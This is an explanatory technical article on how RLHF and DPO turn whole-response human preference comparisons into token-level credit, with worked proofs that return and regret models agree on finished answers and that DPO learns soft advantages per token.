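# Sequence-Level and Token-Level Credit When People Compare Language-Model Responses

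## What a comparison of two answers records and how it is used in training

Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model trained only on large amounts of web text can continue a passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. One of the main ways they do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. To collect preferences, developers usually have a person read two complete answers to the same prompt and mark the better one.

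A rater judges a whole answer, while training changes the probabilities of single tokens. The problem of credit is how to turn a verdict on several hundred tokens into a change at each of them. Credit is the share of a response's score that a training method assigns to one token or stretch of tokens. A prior question is what the verdict measures. The rater may be adding up everything good in an answer, or judging how far it fell short of the best one available.

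### One pair and its label

In an example from Lambert's book, a user writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. One answer briskly tells the user that they will be fine and should run through the slides a few times, sleep, and stop overthinking. The other calls the situation stressful, suggests doing one quick practice run and picking the one or two points that matter most, and then gives the user permission to rest.

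Suppose a rater prefers the second answer. The dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as $(x, y^+, y^-)$. The entry doesn't record what led to the preference, which could have been the second answer's sympathy at the start, its advice about the main points, or the curt tone of the other answer.

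Actual datasets record a little more than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes some 40,000 comparisons collected for the chip maker NVIDIA. Three to five raters compared each pair of responses, judging only the last reply when a conversation had several turns. Each rater chose one of six grades, from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, or declared neither response valid, and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. The team kept the three grades that agreed most and discarded pairs where even those differed by more than two points. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the three grades and rounded the result. Positive grades favour the second response, so grades of 1, 2 and 2 become a 2 in its favour. Grades of 1, 1 and −1 become 0, a tie. The team published the ties but did not train reward models on them. Agreement on the remaining pairs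 was high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the team acknowledges that the filtering accounts for part of that.

The responses averaged about 1,700 characters, or perhaps 400 tokens. Lambert describes the common practice as reducing graded labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards most of their extra detail. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of the preference as a margin in training, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing returns. So the reward model usually gets a single bit about two responses totalling some 800 tokens, and the bit may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a false answer, and that two reasonable labellers may disagree.

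### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn such labels into numbers, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score and that a rater's choice is a noisy reflection of the difference between two scores. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. With scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ for two answers to a prompt $x$, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

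$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the model predicts that 73 out of 100 raters will choose the first, because $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. If the scores differed by 2, it would predict 88, and if they were equal, 50.

Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 2 by itself therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, states that the data do not identify the zero of the scale. The scores can even be shifted by a different constant for every prompt, because each comparison stays within one prompt and the constant cancels. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey,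 reports the proof that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged. This freedom will matter a good deal in the discussion of return and regret.

The Bradley-Terry model also uses one scale for all raters, so it treats the 27 raters who chose the other answer as noise. They may instead have had different tastes, which the model cannot represent.

### One score, read at the last token

A model may write millions of answers during training, too many for people to rate, so a second language model rates them instead. To build it, developers take a pretrained model and add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation at one position into a single number. They feed in the prompt followed by the response and read the number at the final token, normally the special token that marks the end of the response. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes this design,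 and Lambert's current edition, of September 2026, still gives it as the default. The result is a sequence-level reward model, which gives each response a single score.

To train it, developers score both responses of a pair and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other response, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is the starting loss of an uninformed model. Each training step raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other, and this adjustment is strongest for pairs that the reward model currently gets wrong.

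OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, whose method later projects followed, had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt. It then split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. The method can also be used on a small scale. In *OR Else*, the reward model is a frozen language model of about a billion parameters with a trainable head of about a million, fitted to 8,000 pairs.

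Under the last-token rule, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes it, the loss uses only the output at the final token, and developers discard the outputs at every other position, both in training and afterwards. The final score can still reflect the whole answer, because in the transformer networks that these models use, the representation at each position draws on all the text before it, and the last position comes after the full response. The sympathetic opening in the example can therefore raise the final score. The loss does not constrain the outputs at earlier positions, so whether they mean anything has to be measured.

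### One payment at the end, and a penalty

In the third step the language model writes answers and learns from their scores. Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model in training, the policy. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a copy of the policy frozen before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the policy's answers, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human preference, and a policy trained on the score alone tends to produce badly written text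 that still scores well.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the penalty splits into a sum over tokens. The score does not split. In practice, then, the training pays token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & t=T\\ 0 & t<T.\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose a three-token answer scores 2 and $\beta = 0.1$. If the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the penalty for that token is $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about 0.07. If the two models assign the same probabilities to the other two tokens, those tokens have no penalty. The full score of 2 is added at the end token, so the total reward is about 1.93.

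A reward at the last token can change the probability of the first because the learning algorithm multiplies the update at each token by a coefficient. Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute this coefficient. REINFORCE, the oldest, uses the return, which is the total reward from that token onward. Developers of language models do not discount later rewards, so (leaving the penalty aside) the return from every token is the same final score, and a filler word gets the same coefficient as the tokens in the sentence that won the comparison. In the three-token answer, each token gets a coefficient of 2.

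Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of the early RLHF systems, adds a value model that predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. The coefficient becomes an advantage, which is roughly how much better things turned out than predicted. If the value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 1.5 before the third, and the three-token answer then scores 2, in the simplest version the first token gets 0, the second 1 and the third 0.5. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), popular for reasoning tasks, has no value model and instead compares the scores of several answers sampled for the same prompt. If four answers score 2, 1, 0 and 1, every token of the first is credited with 1, its margin over the group's average, before rescaling. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and fits the comparisons by changing the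 language model's own probabilities.

### A single action or many

Researchers call a problem with one choice and an immediate payoff a bandit. The reward model learns its score as if the task were a bandit problem, with the whole response as the one choice. PPO then trains the policy with a value function that works token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls this combination "an interesting contradiction". It is less of a concern for Lambert, who sees the whole response as the action. He says developers leave out discounting so that the algorithm treats all the tokens as part of that one action.

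The two views contradict each other less than they seem to. According to a standard derivation that Wang and colleagues reproduce in their survey, subtracting from each token's coefficient any number that depends only on the text before that token leaves the average update unchanged. An exact value function supplies such a number. Giving every token a 2 and giving the three tokens 0, 1 and 0.5 therefore move the policy in the same direction, averaged over many sampled answers. The token-by-token version is less noisy and so needs fewer samples. The equivalence weakens in practice because a learned value model makes errors, and the common methods that use its predictions to reduce noise let those errors into the update. Still, the disagreement between the two views concerns the efficiency and bias of learning from a given score. It does not by itself show that the policy is being trained toward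 the wrong target.

To describe the token view exactly, Rafailov and colleagues define a token-level decision process. The state is the text so far, prompt included. The action is the next token. Taking the action appends the token to the text, with no element of chance, and the process stops at the end token. Any token may now carry a reward of its own, and the Bradley-Terry model applies to the sums:

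$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r^+_t - \sum_{t} r^-_t\Big).$$

The standard recipe is the case in which every token's reward except the last is zero. For a three-token answer, the rewards (0, 0, 2), (1, 1, 0) and (5, −3, 0) all add up to 2. Against an answer whose rewards add up to 1, each set gives the three-token answer a 73% chance of being preferred, so one comparison cannot distinguish them.

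### Return, value, advantage and regret

In a simplified, made-up version of the presentation example, each answer has two tokens. The first is either a warm opening, worth 1, or a blunt one, worth 0. The second is either a useful tip, worth 2, or filler, worth 0. A rater compares an answer with a blunt opening and a useful tip to one with a warm opening and filler.

The *partial return* of a piece of behaviour is the sum of the rewards inside it. It is 0 + 2 = 2 for the blunt answer and 1 + 0 = 1 for the warm one. It is called "partial" because the piece may end before the task is over. For a complete answer, the partial return equals the return.

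The *value* of a state is the total reward expected from that point on, here assuming the best possible continuation. Before the first token, it is 1 + 2 = 3. After either opening, it is 2, because the response can still include the useful tip.

The *optimal advantage* of an action is its reward, plus the value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the state it started from. The blunt opening gets 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 and the warm one 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. The useful tip gets 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, and filler gets 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. A best action scores zero and anything worse scores below zero. (A variant that takes the penalty into account can go above zero.)

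*Regret* is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed. The blunt answer has a regret of 1 + 0 = 1, and the warm one has a regret of 0 + 2 = 2.

| Answer | Measure | Opening | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, useful tip | reward | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| | optimal advantage | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Warm, filler | reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | optimal advantage | 0 | −2 | −2 |

PPO estimates a different advantage, which compares an action with what the current policy would do on average. If the policy picks the tip and the filler equally often, the value after an opening is 1, so the useful tip has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1. Its advantage over the best continuation is 0.

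Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge behaviour by its regret. They kept the logistic formula but replaced the difference in returns with the difference in regrets, so the behaviour with less regret is more likely to be chosen. Their work comes from control tasks, where raters compare short clips of behaviour and the two models can make very different predictions. One of their examples is a task with a reward of −1 per step until the goal is reached. If both clips start five steps from the goal, the starting value is −5. Two steps towards the goal give a return of −2 and end at a value of −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away also give a return of −2 but end at a value of −7, so the regret is 4. Because the returns are equal, the return model gives each clip a 50% chance of being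 chosen. The regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance, and most people would surely choose it.

In another of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, while a second has just avoided a crash but been scraped. Counting only the reward inside the clip favours the first car. Judging by regret has a limitation too, because the rater must recognise the best action when it appears. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible when the rater lacks expertise.

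### Two separate questions

Knox and colleagues list InstructGPT among the many projects that assume labels reflect return. This assumption about what labels measure doesn't determine how credit is assigned within a response. A developer can treat the label as a measure of return and still give every token of the response the same coefficient, as REINFORCE does, or treat it as a measure of regret and score only the response as a whole.

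In the miniature example, the label does not determine how to credit individual tokens. The differences in returns and in regrets are both 2 − 1, so both readings predict that 73% of raters will prefer the blunt answer with the useful tip. This agreement is not a coincidence, although the clips above show that it does not always hold. If the label measures return and the credit goes to tokens, the useful tip gets the whole 2 and the blunt opening gets nothing. If it measures regret, the tip gets nothing, because it was the right thing to write, and the opening gets a penalty of 1. A developer who scores only whole responses has a 2 and a 1, which don't show how to credit the opening.

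## Proof: when return and regret predict the same choice

In the presentation example, a rater who added up rewards and a rater who judged regret favoured the blunt answer equally often. A few lines of algebra prove that the same holds for every pair of finished answers to a single prompt. They also show which comparisons the proof does not cover, and for some of those the two models predict opposite choices.

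### Why the values cancel

Suppose a model writes $n$ tokens. It starts in state $s_0$, the prompt. Token $t$ earns a reward $r_t$, possibly zero, and turns the state $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$. As in the token-level decision process described earlier, this step is deterministic. (The model does pick its tokens at random, but the pick is the action. Chance would matter here only if something random happened after the pick.)

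Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of a state under the best continuation. The regret of one step is its optimal advantage with the sign reversed:

$$\text{regret}_t = V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big].$$

Now add up the steps. $V^*(s_1)$ enters with a minus sign as the end of one step and with a plus sign as the start of the next, so it drops out, and so does the value of every other state in between. That leaves

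$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big],$$

the start value minus the sum of the rewards collected and the end value. For the warm answer with filler, the start value was 3, the rewards came to 1 and nothing more could be earned at the end, so the regret is 3 − (1 + 0) = 2, as before.

The regret model feeds the second answer's regret minus the first's into the logistic function. Written out, with $R$ for the rewards collected, that difference is

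$$(R_1 - R_2) + \big(V^*_{\text{end},1} - V^*_{\text{end},2}\big) - \big(V^*_{\text{start},1} - V^*_{\text{start},2}\big).$$

If both answers respond to the same prompt, they have the same start value, so the last bracket is zero. If both are finished, no further reward is possible, so both end values are zero and the middle bracket is too. Only $R_1 - R_2$ is left, which is what the return model uses, so the two models give identical probabilities.

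Knox and colleagues noted this in a single sentence when they proposed the regret model in 2022. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeat it in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows the step in which the start value cancels.

The result holds wherever the rewards fall in the answer and whether or not the answers have the same length. It also holds if the whole response counts as one action, which is the case $n = 1$, or if later rewards are discounted, as long as both models use the same discount. The logistic function can be replaced by any rule that depends only on the difference between two scores, because that difference is the same in both models.

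The rater also doesn't need to know what the best answer would be. Suppose the rater in the presentation example wrongly believes that a perfect reply is worth 10, when it is really worth 3. The rater then assigns the two replies regrets of 8 and 9 instead of the true 1 and 2. The difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 73%. A rater's lack of expertise is generally a problem for the regret model, but here it matters only if the rater holds the two answers to different standards.

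Rearranging the formula for a finished answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives

$$-\text{regret}(y) = \text{return}(y) - V^*(x).$$

Return and negative regret differ by a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the difference affects neither comparisons between answers to the same prompt nor the best policy. A reward model trained on finished answers may therefore have learned either one, and a developer who confuses them is still training towards the same policy.

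### A tree with four answers

A smaller example shows both the agreement and what it leaves out. A model writes two tokens, first A or B and then X or Y. The reward comes only at the end and is 2 for AX, 0 for AY, and 1 for BX or BY.

The value after A is 2, because the model can still write X. The value after B is 1, whatever comes next. The value of the prompt is 2, because the model can still choose A.

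| Answer | Return | Regret | Reward of each token | Optimal advantage of each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 2 | 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| AY | 0 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| BX | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| BY | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |

Return and regret add up to 2, the value of the prompt, in every row. AX's return is 1 higher than BX's (2 against 1) and its regret is 1 lower (0 against 1), so both models predict that 73% of raters will choose AX. AX and AY differ by 2 on both measures, so both models predict that 88% will choose AX.

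If we cut the answers off after the first token and ask raters to compare A with B, neither answer has earned any reward yet, so the return model predicts 50% for A. The regret of A is 2 − (0 + 2) = 0 and the regret of B is 2 − (0 + 1) = 1, so the regret model predicts 73% for A.

As in the presentation example, the two models credit tokens differently even when they agree about finished answers. The return model gives all the credit here to the last token, so in BX, X has a reward of 1. The advantage of B is −1, and the advantage of X is 0 because no other token would have done better after B. In AY, both tokens have zero reward, so the rewards don't show that A was a good start and Y spoiled it. The advantages are 0 for A and −2 for Y.

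Both sets of credit make AX the best answer. Knox and colleagues (2023) prove that replacing a task's rewards with its optimal advantages leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The best action in every state then has a reward of 0, so no policy can total more than 0, and picking the highest-scoring action each time achieves that total. In the tree, A scores 0 and B scores −1, and after A, X scores 0 and Y scores −2. With the original rewards, A and B both score 0 at the first token, so a learner has to use the continuations to find out which is better. Knox and colleagues also found that, in small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when it used the advantages.

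So when advantages are exact, the credit can affect how quickly a model learns without affecting what the model should end up doing. Estimated advantages may be off by a constant, which can matter when answers vary in length. If the best next token always scored slightly above zero, a longer answer would get more total reward simply for being longer.

In the tree, the advantages can be calculated from the four returns by comparing the maximum score below each token. If the penalty for departing from the reference model is included, a soft maximum replaces the maximum, which changes the advantages. Real text has too many possible answers to do this. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion two-token answers, so any method that credits tokens by advantage has to estimate it.

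### What breaks each condition

The proof needs a shared prompt, finished answers and no random events between tokens. Violating any one of these is enough to separate the models:

| Comparison | Return model | Regret model |
|---|---|---|
| AX against BX, both finished | 73% | 73% |
| A against B, both cut off | 50% | 73% |
| A, cut off, against BX, finished | 27% | 73% |
| AX against an answer worth 3 to another prompt, where the best is worth 5 | 27% | 88% |
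| A search that turned out badly against an answer from memory | 27% | 73% |

Each percentage is the predicted share of raters who choose the first answer named.

Developers usually cap the number of tokens a model may write, so some answers are cut off. When this happens to only one of the two answers, the return and regret models can disagree. For example, if A is cut off after earning 0 and BX finishes with 1, the return model favours BX. The regret model favours A, because A was on course to earn 2.

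This reversal requires a rater who considers how the response would continue after the cut. If the rater instead treats the truncated text as all the user will receive, the answer ends at the cut, so the end value is zero and the two models again predict the same choice. Instructions could tell raters which way to treat the text.

Cutting both answers at the same length creates another problem, which affects only the return model. Suppose a learned reward is too high by 0.01 at every token. Two answers cut at 400 tokens each gain 4 points, so the predicted choice doesn't change and the labels can't reveal the error. Yet a model trained on this reward would earn more by rambling. Knox and colleagues give an example in their 2022 paper, using a task with a reward of −1 per step. If the reward were +1 instead, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever, but the return model's predictions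 for clips of equal length would stay the same. Labels can reveal the error when the answers are finished and differ in length. If one has 300 tokens and the other 500, the extra 0.01 per token changes the difference between their returns by 2.

Some training methods need judgments of intermediate steps, for instance in a mathematical argument. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge such steps by imagining how the reasoning will continue. If so, the end values affect these judgments.

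The preference between A and B depends on whose continuation people imagine. In the tree, the best continuation makes A worth 2 and B worth 1. If a coin flip decides between X and Y instead, A and B are both worth 1 on average, and the preference for A disappears. Automatic labels have the same problem, because developers often score a step by sampling completions from it and counting how many reach the right answer, and that count depends on the model that writes the completions.

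A rater can also be wrong about the future. Suppose a rater believes that B leads to a brilliant ending worth 4, when no such ending exists. That rater will choose A over B only 12% of the time, and a learner that treats these choices as accurate advantages will wrongly rank B as the better start. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose modeling each choice as the rewards collected plus the rater's own estimate of future rewards, and fitting the two parts separately. They show that, with unlimited data, this recovers the right rewards even when the rater's beliefs are false. But in a simulated grid of only 25 cells, they needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

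They also show that the opposite mistake can do harm. In their example, an agent in a good state can stay there for a slightly negative reward, or move for zero reward to a bad state where every step gives a reward of −1. A rater who compares single steps by their reward prefers the move. A learner that interprets this preference as an advantage will conclude that moving is the best action and leave the good state.

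The end values cancel if both pieces end in the same state, and in the grid this sped up learning. Matching end states doesn't help with text, where the state is everything written so far and two different drafts can't reach the same state partway through. In general, only finishing the drafts removes the end values, and even a finished reply may not end the conversation, since the user may write back.

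Suppose someone compares AX with an answer to a different, easier prompt. That answer is worth 3, but the best answer to its prompt is worth 5. The 3-point answer wins by return, 3 to 2, but loses by regret, because it fell 2 short while AX was perfect. Preference datasets normally avoid this by pairing answers to the same prompt, including any earlier conversation. A thumbs-up on a single answer has the same problem, because no second answer cancels the start value.

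So far, each token has led to exactly one next state. This no longer holds when a model can call a tool, such as web search, whose result it can't foresee. Suppose an answer from memory is worth 1 for certain, while a search leads to an answer worth 4 or 0 with equal probability. The search is worth 2 on average, so it is the right choice and has zero regret, even when it fails and the return is 0. A rater who judges by return will usually prefer the answer from memory to the failed search, while one who judges by regret will usually prefer the failed search.

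For finished answers, the relation between the two becomes

$$\text{return} = V^*(x) - \text{regret} + \text{luck},$$

where luck is the sum, over all steps, of how much better things turned out than the action deserved on average. The failed search has a return of 2 − 0 − 2 = 0. Two answers with different luck can rank one way by return and the other way by regret.

Comparisons based only on outcomes can fail to show whether a gamble was worth taking. In an example from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one leads to a win or a loss with equal probability, where a loss gives −10. Raters who always choose the higher reward rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the reward for winning is 11 or 9, but the gamble is worth taking only if it is 11.

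Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe an intermediate model, in which a rater cares about how much the expected outcome changed from start to end, including changes due to luck. For finished answers to one prompt, this model again predicts the same choices as return, so random events make the models' predictions differ only if the rater judges the decision itself. In a driving game with tunnels that led to random exits, the researchers tried to steer people towards regret by asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and towards expected outcomes by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" With ten people per condition, neither question moved choices towards its target by a statistically significant amount.

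### Why a better fit is no evidence here

Most comparisons used to train language models have been between finished answers to the same prompt, written without tools. On these comparisons, the two models assign the same probability to every label whatever the rewards are, so they have the same loss on any dataset of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly observe that the focus on single-step decisions has the effect of "collapsing differences between preference models".

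If a reward model described as regret-based predicts such labels better than one described as return-based, the improvement must come from another difference between the models, such as architecture or a better-behaved approximation. Neither a better nor a worse result is evidence about whether raters think in terms of regret.

Knox and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that regret is the better interpretation of how developers train chatbots, though they concede that the code is the same under both interpretations. One of their reasons is that the return interpretation requires developers to ignore everything after the current reply without justification. That is a fair point about long conversations, but it doesn't apply to a single question and answer, where nothing follows the reply. Their other reason is that regret fitted human choices better in grid worlds, where people compared short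 clips, many of them unfinished.

The result also depends on how regret is defined. Kim and colleagues measure each step against what the policy that wrote the answer would go on to do, rather than against the best continuation, so the intermediate values no longer cancel. If a coin flip chose the second token in the tree, AX and BX would both have a regret of 1 under this definition (leaving the penalty aside), and the prediction would be 50% even though both answers are finished. Finished comparisons could therefore, in principle, distinguish this version of regret from return. Their mathematics experiments can't show whether raters follow this version or return, because the preferred solution in each training pair was simply the correct one.

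Distinguishing the original regret model from the return model requires comparisons that break one of the conditions. In the tree, about 35 independent labels on A against B would usually be enough to tell 73% from 50%. But the 50% comes from assuming that all the reward arrives at the end. If A itself earned 2, B earned 1 and Y after A earned −2, the four finished answers would have the same returns as before, and the return model would also predict 73% for A against B. In general, using the advantages as rewards lets the return model reproduce the choices of any regret-based rater. The grid-world experiments avoided this problem by teaching people the rewards before asking for their preferences. Nobody can tell raters of prose what each token is worth, so a test on unfinished answers has to start with an assumption about where the rewards fall.

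## Proof: what direct preference optimization learns about each token

A return model can match any regret-based rater if its token rewards are the optimal advantages. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns something very close to this. The number it assigns to each token is an advantage, even though its original derivation treats the whole response as one action and assumes that labels measure reward.

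### The whole response as one action

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that PPO also maximises, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. Suppose for the moment that someone knows the reward of every possible response to a prompt $x$, and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

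Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A little algebra then turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

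In the two-token tree from the previous section, the answers are worth 2 (AX), 0 (AY), 1 (BX) and 1 (BY). Let the reference model choose each token with probability 1/2, so that each answer starts at 25%, and let $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = (e^2 + e^0 + e^1 + e^1)/4 \approx 3.456$, and the best policy writes AX 53.4% of the time, AY 7.2%, and BX and BY 19.7% each. Its average value is 1.462 and its penalty is 0.222, which leaves 1.240, the logarithm of $Z$. Always writing AX would give a value of 2 and a penalty of 1.386, which leaves 0.614, less than the 1 that the reference model gets without training.

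In reality nobody knows the rewards, so DPO runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it either. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction about human choices that contains no reward at all, only probabilities. Developers put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and minimise, over the labelled pairs,

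$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

A response's implicit reward is its scaled log-ratio. For the best policy in the tree, AX has an implicit reward of 2 − 1.240 = 0.760 and BX has 1 − 1.240 = −0.240. The difference is 1, so the predicted share of raters who choose AX over BX is 73%, the same as before.

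For a finished answer, negative regret was the return minus a constant for the prompt, and the implicit reward has the same form. The constant for regret is 2, the highest return of any answer, while the constant for DPO is 1.240, the highest return any policy can achieve after the penalty is subtracted. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) also prove that every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in log-ratio form, which differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

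### The same loss, one token at a time

Nothing so far mentions tokens. In *From r to Q*, published a year later, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) derive DPO again in the token-level decision process. They define two quantities together:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta},$$

with $V^* = 0$ once the answer has ended. $Q^*$, the soft Q-function, counts the token's own reward, a charge for tokens that the reference model rarely writes, and everything still to come. $V^*$ is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values on offer. Researchers call an equation that defines the value of one state through the value of the next a Bellman equation, and this pair is its soft version. The best policy chooses each token with probability

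$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

The calculation works backward from the end of the tree. After A, X has a Q-value of 2 + log ½ = 1.307 and Y has −0.693, so the soft value is 1.434. After B, both tokens have a Q-value of 0.307, so the soft value is 1. At the prompt, A has a Q-value of 0.741 and B has 0.307, so the soft value is 1.240. This matches the earlier result because the soft value of a prompt is always $\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy picks A 60.7% of the time and then X 88.1% of the time, so it produces A followed by X 53.4% of the time, as before.

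A language model produces its probabilities in this way. Its last layer outputs one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them to add up to 1. The logits multiplied by $\beta$ can therefore serve as Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) conclude that any language model is already the optimal soft Q-function for some reward function, though they add that this reward may be badly behaved. The conclusion applies even to an untrained network, so it doesn't show that the logits represent anything people want.

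The claim rests on a one-to-one match between reward functions and Q-functions. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the rewards from the Q-values, and the backward calculation from the tree gives the Q-values from the rewards. Two different reward functions can't share a Q-function. If we compare them from the ends of the answers back towards the prompt, we reach a first point where they disagree. All later rewards are the same, so the next state has the same value under both. Since the rewards at that point differ, the Q-values must differ too. The argument requires that the process never return to an earlier state. This is true of text, because every token makes it longer, but not of a maze in which a robot can walk in circles.

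The last step is a sum. Combining the Bellman equation with the formula for the best policy gives the reward of a single token,

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Over a whole response, each intermediate value enters once with a plus and once with a minus, as in the regret proof, and

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

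For AX this is 2 = 1.240 + 0.194 + 0.566. Two answers to one prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels as $Z(x)$ did. Because token probabilities multiply, the sum of token log-ratios is the log-ratio of the response, and the loss is the DPO loss again. A developer therefore runs the same code and gets the same model whether they treat a response as a single action or as a sequence of tokens.

### Each log-ratio is a soft advantage

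Solved for the log-ratio, the equation for a single token becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the definition of the optimal advantage, with soft values in place of ordinary ones.

| Token | Reward | Soft value before | Soft value after | Log-ratio | Ordinary optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
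| A | 0 | 1.240 | 1.434 | 0.194 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.240 | 1 | −0.240 | −1 |
| X after A | 2 | 1.434 | 0 | 0.566 | 0 |
| Y after A | 0 | 1.434 | 0 | −1.434 | −2 |
| X or Y after B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log-ratios of AX add up to 0.760 and those of BX to −0.240. The gap of 1 equals the difference in return. DPO thus fits comparisons of returns while learning an advantage for each token.

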